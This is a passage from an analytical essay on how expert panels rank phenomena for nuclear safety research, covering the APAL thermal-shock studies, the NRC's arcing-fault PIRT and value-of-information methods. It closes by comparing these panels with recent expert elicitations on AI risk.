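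Scaling analysis needs no votes and may not need a large code either. Engineers use it mainly to design small test rigs that behave like a full-sized plant. Novak Zuber, who worked at the NRC, developed a widely used version around 1990. The analyst writes a balance for some quantity, such as energy, and estimates how much each process would change it during the accident. If the system stores energy *E* and process *i* adds or removes energy at a rate *q*ᵢ for a time *t*, its ratio is

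Πᵢ = *q*ᵢ*t*/*E*.

Suppose the water beside the vessel wall holds 20 gigajoules more than it would at the temperature of the emergency water. Over 1,000 seconds, the cold injection removes energy at 10 megawatts, the hot metal returns 2 megawatts, and 0.02 megawatts leaks out through the insulation. The ratios of the energy transferred by each process to the 20 gigajoules are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, which give both the order of the processes and their relative sizes.

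This makes scaling especially useful for justifying a "low" rating. Even if the analyst has underestimated the leak tenfold, the true ratio is still only 0.01. The method is weaker when processes affect one another or change quickly, because the simple ratio assumes a steady rate. It also ranks processes by size, so a large process that specialists know precisely will rank above a smaller one that contributes more uncertainty.

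### Thermal shock in the APAL project

The European project Advanced PTS Analysis for LTO (APAL) combined an expert PIRT with calculated rankings. PTS stands for pressurised thermal shock, and LTO for long-term operation. If emergency water suddenly chills the wall of an old reactor vessel while the pressure inside is still high, a small crack in the steel could grow. The European Commission's project summary on CORDIS, *Advanced PTS Analysis for LTO*, describes a base case with a 50 cm² break in the pipe that carries hot water out of the vessel. The partners created a PIRT and then calculated 59 to 130 versions of the accident to cover the uncertainties.

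Prošek (2023), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis of Hot Leg Loss of Coolant Accident*, applied APAL's results to a similar break in a smaller plant with two coolant loops. APAL's partners had produced their PIRT by expert judgment after looking at earlier tables for other accidents, and it was the basis for choosing the uncertain inputs. Prošek left out four of these inputs as not very significant for this break and ran the NRC's RELAP5 code 130 times with the remaining 15.

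Five of the 15 had the most influence:

- the temperature of the water from the high-pressure injection pumps
- the flow from those pumps
- the initial pressure in the reactor
- a coefficient for pressure losses in the pipes
- a coefficient in the model of how fast water escapes through the break.

The order of importance changed during the accident. About 1,000 seconds after the break, the initial pressure had the most effect on the temperature of the vessel wall where the cold water enters. The break coefficient mattered most at about 3,000 seconds, and the temperature of the injected water mattered most after 4,000 seconds. A panel that gives each phenomenon one rating for the whole accident cannot show these changes, although some panels have used separate tables for separate phases.

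A later study supports the general picture. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for Hot-Leg LOCA in Two-Loop PWR* (Prošek, 2025) compared 208 runs, using 15 inputs from APAL, with a method that changed one input at a time and needed only 31 runs. Both methods identified the same four inputs as most influential, in a slightly different order.

Prošek's 2023 paper does not compare the calculated order with the experts' importance ratings, so it does not show whether these were the inputs the experts had rated highest. It does show that the code responded strongly to several inputs on a short list of plausible ones, and less strongly to the other ten. This modestly supports the experts' selection, but it is not evidence about how well they ranked the inputs within that selection or about inputs they had left out.

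The choice of figure of merit could also change the ranking. Perret, Clifford and Mora Mendez (2025), in *Pressurized Thermal Shock Analysis with Uncertainty Propagation for the APAL Project*, extended the calculation from the water to the steel to find how brittle the vessel could safely become. They then looked for the most relevant inputs. An input that strongly affects the wall temperature late in the accident may matter little if the danger of cracking has already passed.

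### What a calculated ranking leaves to the experts

Experts still have to choose the inputs, and the calculation cannot correct an omission. Prošek's 130 runs could not have shown that any of the four discarded inputs was important, because the runs did not vary them. Experts usually choose the ranges too. Mesado, Miro and Verdu, in *Application case for phase III of UAM-LWR benchmark*, pointed out that analysts without experimental data must base the input distributions on expert judgment, which could introduce bias.

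Prošek's 2023 study shows how much the range chosen for an input can matter. The code's default break coefficient was 0.14, but the chosen distribution was centered near 0.93. With the listed parameters, only about one random draw in a million would be as low as 0.14. Changing the coefficient from 0.14 to 0.93 in the reference calculation made the pressure and temperature fall noticeably faster. So either the default was a very poor choice for this accident or the distribution was in the wrong place, and more runs from that distribution could not show which.

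An important input can also rank low because it varies over a narrow range. Prošek gave the reactor's power a standard deviation of only 1%, which is reasonable because operators measure it well. Power was not among the top five inputs, but this does not mean that it has little effect on an accident. An expert's "high" rating for importance is compatible with a low calculated contribution to uncertainty.

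Calculations also cannot be used to rank a process that the code leaves out, which may have affected the 2001 panel's votes on fuel relocation. If a fuel code assumed that the buffer in a TRISO particle always separated cleanly from the inner carbon layer, incomplete separation would have no effect on the results, however many times the code was run. Even a code that includes the relevant processes can model them incorrectly. In the LOFT test that the Maryland group used, instruments recorded a peak cladding temperature of 1170 K, but the code calculated 1050 K. The inputs that best explain changes in the calculated temperature may not explain this 120 K difference.

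Different calculations can also disagree. In *Techniques for Sensitivity Analysis in Severe Accidents*, Angelucci, Herranz and Paci (2026) applied several techniques to a simulated accident in which a plant loses all its electrical power. They found that the techniques agreed to some extent, and concluded that analysts still needed expert judgment to check that the results made physical sense. This is sensible advice, but it means that experts help to validate the calculations meant to check their rankings.

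When a panel's ranking differs from a code's, the difference does not show which is wrong. Suppose a panel rates a phenomenon "high" but it ranks near the bottom in the code's results. The analyst can first check whether the code models the phenomenon at all, whether the input range is wide enough, and whether both rankings refer to the same outcome and the same phase of the accident. If none of these explains the difference, the panel's view of the physics conflicts with the code's model of it, and someone will have to run an experiment to find out which is right.

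## Do the rankings bias what gets tested?

The ranking partly determines which experiments are run, because sponsors seldom pay to test phenomena that are not on the shortlist. Tests will therefore probably reveal most of the phenomena that the panel wrongly rated "high" but few of those it wrongly rated "low", since these may never be tested.

The closest published criticisms each support only part of this argument. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe) concludes that experts often judge probabilities badly when they lack relevant data or feedback on outcomes. A panel gets no feedback on phenomena that nobody tests, but the chapter is about expert judgement in general. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards criticised PIRTs directly in *Assessment of the Quality of Selected NRC Research Projects* (2019), writing that all the PIRT guidance it had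 seen gave little help with bias. It also warned that experts who have not seen an event in 20 years may assume it cannot happen. However, the committee did not claim that low ratings had kept anyone from testing something important, and it considered a PIRT a sound way to help set research priorities.

### An invented panel that misses four phenomena

Suppose a panel rates 100 phenomena, of which 20 matter. It flags 16 of those 20 for research, along with 8 that do not matter.

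| | Matter | Do not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |

The sponsor tests all 24 flagged phenomena, and every test gives the right answer. The tests confirm two thirds of the panel's choices but reveal none of the four phenomena the panel missed, because those were not flagged.

Now suppose the sponsor also tests 10 of the 76 unflagged phenomena, chosen at random. The chance that all four missed phenomena are among the 66 left untested is

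66/76 × 65/75 × 64/74 × 63/73 ≈ 0.56.

The sponsor therefore has about a 44% chance of finding at least one. For a 90% chance, it would need 33 random tests, more than it ran on the whole shortlist.

Random tests are more useful for estimating how much a panel has missed. A second panel could have the same shortlist and the same test results in a field where 60 of the 100 phenomena matter. It would have found only 27% of the important phenomena, compared with the first panel's 80%, but testing the shortlist would not reveal the difference. Ten random tests of unflagged phenomena would find about six important ones for the second panel, on average, and only about 0.5 for the first. Finding none would be reassuring but not conclusive, because if a panel had missed 18, ten random tests would still fail to find any about 5% of the time.

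Real tests are less clear-cut, because importance is a matter of degree and full-scale experiments are expensive. A sponsor is unlikely to run ten of them on phenomena its own experts consider trivial. It could more easily afford small separate-effect tests, or sensitivity calculations if the code includes the phenomenon.

### The arcing-fault panel

A PIRT on high-energy arcing faults shows how these problems can arise. In such a fault, a large current jumps between conductors, releasing heat and pressure that can burst the equipment and start a fire. These faults account for about 10% of the nuclear plant fires reported in an international database.

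Between 2014 and 2016, an international group led by the NRC ran 26 full-scale tests, using whatever equipment the participating countries could donate. In the last test, several inches of aluminium oxidised in the housing of a bus duct, which encloses metal bars that carry heavy currents. The resulting fireball melted equipment more than 6 metres away. The existing method for bus ducts assumed that, apart from a cone of debris falling below the fault, molten metal would fly only about half a metre outwards.

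The NRC convened the panel in February 2017 to help plan a second series of tests. *An International Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Expert Elicitation Exercise* (NRC, 2018) covers three scenarios: a fault in an electrical cabinet, in a bus duct, and in a cabinet in a row of others. The figure of merit was the extent of damage to nearby equipment. The organisers kept it broad so that panellists could consider any way the equipment might fail.

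### Where bias could enter

The NRC invited the ten organisations that had taken part in the first tests to send one voting member each. Six did: the NRC itself, two Japanese organisations, and one each from South Korea, Germany and France. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the US power industry, was invited but sent nobody. NRC staff facilitated the meeting, and an NRC employee wrote the report. None of the six members had served on a PIRT panel before.

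Months before the meeting, the NRC gave the panellists an online library and asked them to add anything else they knew of. Besides the works cited in the report, the library held 19 documents. Panellists or their technical advisers had helped write four of them, and three were about burning or exploding aluminium.

| Possible source of bias | What is on record | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
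| Invitations | Only participants in the first tests could send a voting member | Plausible: outsiders might have listed other phenomena |
| Sponsor | The NRC facilitated the panel and had a vote | Plausible, but not demonstrated |
| Research funding | Members' organisations might take part in the next tests | Plausible, but not demonstrated |
| Literature | Three of the 19 additional documents were about aluminium | Plausible: may have drawn attention to aluminium |
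| Making the list | Members listed only phenomena that might matter | Documented: many "high" ratings |
| National practice | Some members thought a scenario improbable or impossible in their own country | Documented: they relied more on judgment than experience |
| Cost | Many of the missing data would require expensive full-scale tests | Documented: members took cost into account when rating how easy data were to get |

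The NRC called the fifth effect "an inevitable selection bias". In the first scenario, panellists rated importance "high" 147 times out of a possible 240, and "low" 29 times. Experts who wanted more research funding might produce the same pattern as selection bias, so the ratings cannot show whether self-interest influenced them. The best-documented case of outside work distorting a rating is still the Idaho analysts in 1989.

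### How the formula set the priorities

To rank the phenomena, the NRC converted "low", "medium" and "high" to 1, 3 and 5, with 2 and 4 for ratings in between. For each group of related phenomena, it then calculated

priority score = average importance / average state of knowledge.

These are eight of the thirteen groups.

| Group | Single cabinet | Bus duct | Row of cabinets | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
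| Vulnerability of nearby equipment | 1.53 | 1.61 | 1.53 and 1.56 | 1.56 | 1 |
| Properties of the arc | 1.33 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.53 | 1 |
| Shields and other protection | 1.75 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Effects of standing in a row | – | – | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Fire inside the damaged equipment | 1.63 | 0.31 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 2 |
| Pressure effects | 1.09 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Cabinet enclosure or duct housing | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 3 |
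| Fire suppression | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 3 |

Oddly, other things being equal, the formula gives higher priority to experiments that are less likely to succeed, because the state of knowledge includes a rating for how easily researchers could get new data. Two phenomena might both be highly important and have poor models and poor existing data. If new data are easy to get for the first, its average state of knowledge is (1 + 1 + 5)/3, or 2.3, and its priority score is 2.1. If new data are very hard to get for the second, its score is 5, and a sponsor who followed the scores would test it first.

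Averaging also hid the concern about duct housings. In the bus duct scenario, the housing scored 1.04 and reached Level 1, mainly because it might contain aluminium. The NRC then averaged this score with those for cabinet enclosures in the other two scenarios, and the combined group fell to Level 3. The 1.04 was itself an average over three aspects of the duct. All six panellists rated its structural design "high" and its ventilation "low", and five rated its mounting "low". On its own, structural design would have scored 1.36, second only to the vulnerability of nearby equipment in that scenario.

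Something similar happened with fire suppression. The panel considered existing models and data on suppression good, so suppression ended up in Level 3. But the formula did not use the panel's more detailed ratings, which covered whether the suppression system would survive the arcing fault. Most of those who rated this called it highly important, at least in the first two scenarios, and the panel rated knowledge of it "low".

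A single doubtful knowledge rating could also change the order. In the first scenario, the panel rated both the models and the data "high" for the pressure wave from the arc. Yet the NRC reported that pressure measurements in the first tests had been noisy and unreliable, and cited this as a reason for low knowledge ratings on pressure. If the panel had rated both the models and the data "low", pressure effects would have scored 2.2 instead of 1.09 and ranked first in that scenario.

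The executive summary gives a different shortlist. It lists pressure effects and internal fires among the Level 1 phenomena, although the ranking table puts both in Level 2, and it omits the effects of standing in a row.

### The advisory committee's review

The advisory committee, a statutory body that reviews the NRC's safety research, gave the exercise 5.3 out of 10, where 5 means "satisfactory". The lowest mark was a 3 for the treatment of uncertainty. The committee saw little evidence of good facilitation, and apparently nobody had made the experts state how uncertain they were about their ratings. It also questioned whether three scenarios were enough.

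Its strongest complaint was about unresolved disagreement. On the presence of fire detection in the first scenario, three panellists voted "high" and three "low", and there is no sign in the report that they discussed why. The committee had faced the same problem while marking the exercise. One reviewer gave an 8 on one criterion and another gave a 2 because they had counted different issues under it. They reached a consensus once they had defined the criterion more carefully.

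The committee also pointed out that the NRC had never justified its formula or its decision to give "unknown" ratings no value. In the NRC's worked example, entries without a value are left out of the average. An "unknown" vote therefore counts as an abstention, even though the panel's definitions describe an uncertain phenomenon as potentially important.

Two of the committee's judgments are less convincing. It wrote that the report did not state what the ratings meant, but the report does define "low", "medium" and "high", although not the ratings in between. The committee also believed that the panel's diversity, with members "working essentially independently with the same data", had prevented groupthink, but experts who share the same data can make the same mistakes. The ratings became more alike as the panel moved from one scenario to the next. All six members agreed on 12 of 40 importance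 entries in the first scenario, 23 of 41 in the second and 29 of 47 in the third. The later scenarios may have been easier to rate, or the members may have learned to use the scale in the same way or begun to follow one another.

### What happened to the concern about aluminium

The panel considered aluminium. In the first two scenarios, all six members rated the material of the bus bars highly important, and five of the six did so in the third. They rated knowledge of it "high", perhaps because anyone can find out whether a bar is copper or aluminium. For the oxidation of materials near the arc, which is how aluminium could add energy to the fault, they almost unanimously rated importance "high" and rated knowledge "low". Together, these ratings point to the right question for research, but they too were in the detailed tables that the formula did not use.

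The concern about aluminium received attention independently of the ranking. In 2016, before the panel met, a joint Japanese and US report described the high heat release from aluminium parts. The NRC issued an information notice about aluminium components in 2017. Nicholas Melly, who had been the agency's voting member on the panel, presented the PIRT results for the NRC at a workshop in April 2018. He also warned that by-products of burning aluminium might cause equipment to fail beyond the boundaries of existing hazard models. The NRC's proceedings of the workshop also cover the handling of aluminium under the agency's programme for generic safety issues.

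Besides tests, the second phase of work produced an NRC research plan for better tools and methods to assess the risk of arcing faults, in support of a proposed generic issue. In July 2022, more than five years after the panel met, the NRC issued a draft report on the frequency and consequences of these faults for public comment. In *High Energy Arc Faults and the Nuclear Plant Fire Protection IOU*, Lochbaum (2018) had complained that the agency had studied the hazard for years without resolving it. He was criticizing the delay, not the panel's priorities, but putting a hazard on a research list does not by itself protect anyone.

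The advisory committee wrote that the first tests had exposed the aluminium problem "serendipitously", and that the effect had not yet appeared in actual plant events. The PIRT neither discovered the problem nor suppressed it. A panel that met before those tests and relied mainly on operating experience could easily have rated the bus bar material lower. The tests found the effect partly because the donated equipment happened to contain aluminium, which supports the case for spending some money outside the ranked list.

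### Replies to the criticism

An integral test may expose a phenomenon however the panel ranked it, as the last arcing-fault test did with the fireball, but it can reveal only what its design allows. In the first series, researchers followed a testing standard and started each arc in a predetermined place with a piece of wire. The results therefore could not show whether the location of a real arc is predictable, which was one of the panel's main questions. Electrical interference also made it hard to tell real pressure peaks from noise.

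Another answer is that a panel can revise its table. The NRC asked its panellists to rate detailed parameters even for phenomena they considered unimportant, because later research might show that these mattered. Some panellists doubted that this was a good use of their time. The extra ratings make a later revision easier, but starting one still requires new evidence, and a low rating makes that evidence less likely to appear.

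A panel can also change what its sponsor wants to test, as the 2001 panel did when it helped persuade NRC staff to take fuel relocation more seriously. The first arcing-fault tests had focused on heat, but after the arcing-fault PIRT, the NRC concluded that researchers should also consider pressure and the effect of conductive particles on electronics. Particles from the arc had already short-circuited laboratory equipment several metres away. In this case the panel widened the research programme, contrary to what the selection argument would suggest.

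Without a PIRT, sponsors would still have to choose among tests, probably based on habit, available equipment or the preferences of a few managers. A written ranking at least shows critics which phenomena the sponsor has decided not to test.

### Ranking by the value of information

Sponsors could instead rank tests by how much the results might improve a decision. The NRC's *Formal Methods of Decision Analysis Applied to Prioritization of Research* (2003) describes this approach and presents it as a complement to PIRTs. Its main example is the choice of the power level at which a reactor may run. Higher power produces more electricity but brings the cladding temperature closer to its limit. If the predicted temperature is very uncertain, the regulator may have to set a lower power level than necessary. The value of perfect information is the expected gain from learning the temperature exactly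 before choosing the power level.

In terms of losses, the general formula is

value of perfect information = (lowest expected loss without the information) − (expected loss with it).

In a hypothetical example, an operator can spend $2 million on shields that work perfectly against an arcing fault. Going without them will cost $20 million on average if a certain phenomenon matters, and nothing if it does not.

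| Chance that the phenomenon matters | Best choice without a test | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No shields | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | No shields | $1.0 million | $0.1 million | $0.9 million |
| 10% | Either | $2.0 million | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |
| 50% | Shields | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
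| 90% | Shields | $2.0 million | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |

At 5%, the operator would not buy shields, and the expected loss would be 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. With a perfect test, the operator would buy shields only in the 5% of cases where the phenomenon matters, at an expected cost of $0.1 million. The test is therefore worth up to $0.9 million.

If experts gave the phenomenon a 90% chance of mattering, the test would be worth only $0.2 million, because the operator would almost certainly buy the shields anyway. The 5% phenomenon is the better candidate for a test here, although a panel would probably rank it well below the 90% one. The order depends on the costs, and testing a phenomenon with only a 1% chance of mattering would be worth slightly less than testing the 90% one.

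The method can also show that testing an important phenomenon has no value for a particular decision. In the NRC example, this would happen if something else already kept the reactor's power too low for cladding temperature to be a concern. A PIRT panel that considered only importance and knowledge might still put the phenomenon at the top of its list.

The calculated value is an upper limit, because real tests rarely remove all uncertainty. It also leaves out some benefits of research, such as discovering better options for later decisions. Assessing projects one at a time is not enough, because a research programme has to cover a range of near-term and long-term needs.

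The greatest difficulty is getting honest probabilities. The NRC warned that overstating uncertainty can be costly and that understating it can be unsafe. Researchers who hope for funding have a reason to overstate it, while experts who are too sure of a low rating will understate it. If those experts see no chance that the rating is wrong, the calculated value of a test is zero, and the phenomenon remains untested, as it would under a PIRT. A sponsor could reduce this risk by asking panellists how likely each "low" rating is to be wrong, and by testing a few randomly chosen unflagged phenomena, since random selection does not depend on anyone's probabilities.

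## What does this imply for expert rankings of AI risk factors?

Like nuclear regulators, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have a long list of things that might go wrong, little direct evidence about most of them, and too little money to study them all. So they ask experts, and some researchers cite nuclear practice as a precedent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, points to the nuclear power industry when it uses expert elicitation to estimate how much an AI system's abilities add to a risk.

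### Four exercises from 2025 and 2026

The largest exercise is a three-round Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Between September and November 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The list came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable such as the global collapse of democracy.

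In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked areas of research rather than risks. For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and on tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). An area's "promise" was the product of its two average scores.

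*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study of one step of one risk. The organisers, mostly from SaferAI, asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help criminals create and deploy malware. They showed the experts five of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest the model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success. Without a model, the chance was 25%.

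Finally, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research, to test whether AI models could predict those preferences. The data also show how far the researchers agreed with one another.

| Exercise | Who answered | Scale | Spread of answers | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 34 to 163 experts per risk | Probability of each of five levels of harm | Widest on the chance of catastrophe | Public, according to the paper |
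| O'Brien and colleagues | 3 to 16 researchers per ranked area | 1 to 5, for importance and tractability | Variance from 0.29 to 2.80 | Averages and counts, with variances for some areas |
| Murray and colleagues | Two small groups | Probability that the criminals succeed | One group well above the other | Printed without names, many with reasons |
| Baig and colleagues | 10 researchers, 4 per proposal | 1 to 5, for overall quality | 53% agreement on pairs before discussion | Available to safety researchers on request |

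### The order depends on the question

These are the five risks with the highest average severity in the MIT study. The third column gives the experts' average probability of catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as they are, with a 95% confidence interval. The last column gives the probability if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe with mitigations |
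|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth on average severity, so the table identifies a group of serious risks but not an order within it. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, ties for first on average severity but comes fourth on the chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, it falls below environmental harm, which has a 12% chance of catastrophe but is not among the five most severe risks. The experts received only a brief description of the mitigations, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts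 may have imagined different policies. A nuclear panel would normally draw up a new table for a new scenario and describe the scenario in more detail.

The order changed again when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation and large-scale disinformation. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it had ranked 20th for severity. The two rankings differ in who answered as well as in what was asked, because only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity.

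AI panels also lack an agreed figure of merit. The MIT severity scale combines ten kinds of harm, including death, financial loss, environmental damage and loss of rights. An expert can call an outcome catastrophic at $100 billion or at a million deaths, depending on which harm they mainly have in mind, and those thresholds imply $100,000 per death. O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion, which implies $100 million per death. Neither team meant to put a price on a life, but the two ratios differ by a factor of a thousand.

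The choice of harms also determines which risks can score highly. Risks to the welfare of AI systems received low ratings in the MIT study, but none of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. The 2001 fuel panel's figure of merit similarly affected its ratings for fuel dispersal.

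Some entries on the MIT list cause others. A race between developers, for example, does harm mainly by making other failures more likely. Some entries also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Nuclear panels have also rated linked phenomena one at a time, but each of their lists describes a single accident.

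### Few votes and missing rows

O'Brien and colleagues' top-ranked area was the study of how new abilities emerge as AI models grow. Three people rated its importance, all giving it the maximum of 5, and four rated its tractability, averaging 4.25. Its promise score, the product of the two, was 21.25. If a fourth person had rated its importance 3, its promise score would have fallen to 19.1 and its rank to joint fourth. The 2001 fuel panel's scores had the same weakness, because both exercises let people skip subjects they did not know well.

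An average score can also hide disagreement. "Feature and circuit analysis", which tries to work out what the parts of an AI model do, came 60th. Seven people rated its importance, with an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of whole-number ratings fit those figures: three 5s, one 4, two 2s and one 1, or two 5s, three 4s and two 1s. In both cases nobody gave it a 3, so the middling average did not represent anyone's opinion. O'Brien and colleagues listed the areas with the most disagreement, which the 2001 panel's ratios did not show.

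The ranking leaves out 29 of the 105 areas because two or fewer people rated their importance or tractability. These include every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. One of them is research into ways of limiting the concentration of power through AI, yet the MIT panel put power centralisation among its most severe risks. A funder who used only the ranked list would not find this research there. The most likely explanation is the respondents' backgrounds, since 84% of those who described their expertise worked in machine learning or computer science. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were not on the original list.

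O'Brien and colleagues did not apply their cut-off consistently. They wrote that the 15 most promising areas all averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two of them scored 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. The 2001 panel made the same kind of mistake with its cut-off of 75.

The MIT panels were larger, but a different set of people judged each risk. Environmental harm was judged by 34 experts and lack of transparency by 163. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts may be especially worried about their own subject. If environmental specialists are more easily alarmed than transparency specialists, some of the gap between the two risks comes from who judged them.

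### Agreement within a group and between groups

Murray and colleagues ran something close to the independent replication that PIRTs lack. After a short joint introduction, they split their experts into two groups, spreading people from the same organisation across them, and gave both groups the same material. These are the estimates for the second exercise, which had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes.

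| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 55%, 40%, 35%, 42% | 27%, 25.1%, 30% |
| After discussion | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Average after discussion | 41.5% | 27.7% |

Discussion narrowed the range within each group, from 20 points to 10 in Group A and from about 5 to 1 in Group B. But the gap between the group averages fell only from about 16 points to 14. Anyone who had seen only Group B would have thought the experts were nearly unanimous.

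The groups mostly disagreed about what the exercises showed. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that real malware involves many messy, connected problems, and that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence that a model could help with them. The 2004 fuel panel had a similar dispute over whether old test results were good enough to predict how new fuel would behave.

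The difference matters for the final risk estimate. The malware step is one of six components in Murray and colleagues' full scenario, which range from the number of criminal groups to the damage per attack. If the other five stay the same, expected damage rises in proportion to the chance of success at the malware step. Group A's average would raise expected damage by 66% and Group B's by 11%.

This experiment was very small. The experts had 15 minutes for each exercise, and by the third only three people in Group A and two in Group B gave estimates. The organisers had also removed the answers of two experts who misunderstood the question. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the exercises got harder. Still, the two groups had the same evidence and reached different answers, much as the two hospital teams did.

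In TASTE, which has a larger sample, Baig and colleagues used an AI model to write 135 research proposals and had four researchers score each one. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare a researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the other pair, who had discussed the proposals separately.

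These preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion, barely better than chance, and 49% afterward. The drop could be due to chance, but talking to one colleague did not bring researchers closer to everyone else. Agreement rose only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where people reported strong confidence after the discussion, where it reached 68%.

The better-known figure of 77% comes from a final set of 92 pairs, which Baig and colleagues selected further. They kept only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, then estimated how often other researchers would agree. Corrected for chance, 77% agreement on a two-way choice is about 0.54, compared with 0.06 for the original 53%. So experienced researchers can often agree on which of two proposals is better when one of them sees a large difference and feels sure of it, but funders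 usually need help with closer decisions.

A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The schedule did allow only 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. More time might well have improved agreement, since 28% of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text or doubt about how closely a proposal had to answer its prompt. But more reading time would not necessarily resolve the 23% that reflected different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

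The MIT study claims consensus on some questions, mainly who is most vulnerable to a risk and who should deal with it, but not on severity. The consensus was mostly at the ends of the scale. For vulnerability, experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". On severity, they differed most over how much probability to give to catastrophe, which is the figure readers are most likely to quote. In later rounds, their earlier answers were already filled in, which makes small changes less likely and stable answers less informative.

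### Forecasts that someone can score

Direct evidence of the experts' accuracy is scarce. None of these four rankings has yet been checked by anything like the tests at Halden and Studsvik. In TASTE, the "correct" answer is another researcher's opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better.

The best records come from forecasts of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts with actual results on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and for Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual).

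These forecasts can be scored because each one specified a number, a date and a test. But they concern capabilities, as do two other records. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk study compared the dates when experts expected a capability with a test of existing models, and Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. Someone can predict a capability well and still misjudge the harm it will do. Murray and colleagues told both their groups exactly what the model could do, and the groups still disagreed about the danger.

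The MIT panel's probabilities are easier to check than a nuclear panel's "high" and "low", at least in principle. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes, and the other six at least 5%. Expected numbers add up even when the events are connected, so these answers imply an average of at least

18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1

entries with a catastrophic outcome by September 2030. If none had one by then, the panel would look too pessimistic, but not decisively so. One disaster could count under several entries, and the experts may have expected the catastrophes to come together or not at all. For the same reason, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as about 22%, if the entries all describe the same disasters, or at least 89%, if they are independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this, and they warn readers not to assume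 the higher figure.

The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. They describe the figures as a summary of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people instead of one million, so the figures are not directly comparable.

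### How far the comparison with reactors holds

The nuclear findings that apply best to AI risk rankings are about procedure. In the AI exercises, too, some scores rested on a few votes, some items were left off the lists, some averages hid split opinions, and some groups converged on different answers.

Nuclear panels' success rates do not carry over to AI panels. The 2001 fuel panel's shortlist for relocation tests held up well, but its members could draw on decades of experiments on similar fuel, and the physics of a falling pellet did not change between 2001 and 2021. AI panels have much less evidence to draw on. Some of the risks they rank also involve people who adapt to safeguards, such as criminals who look for another route when one is blocked, whereas palladium does not change its behaviour in response to a better fuel coating.

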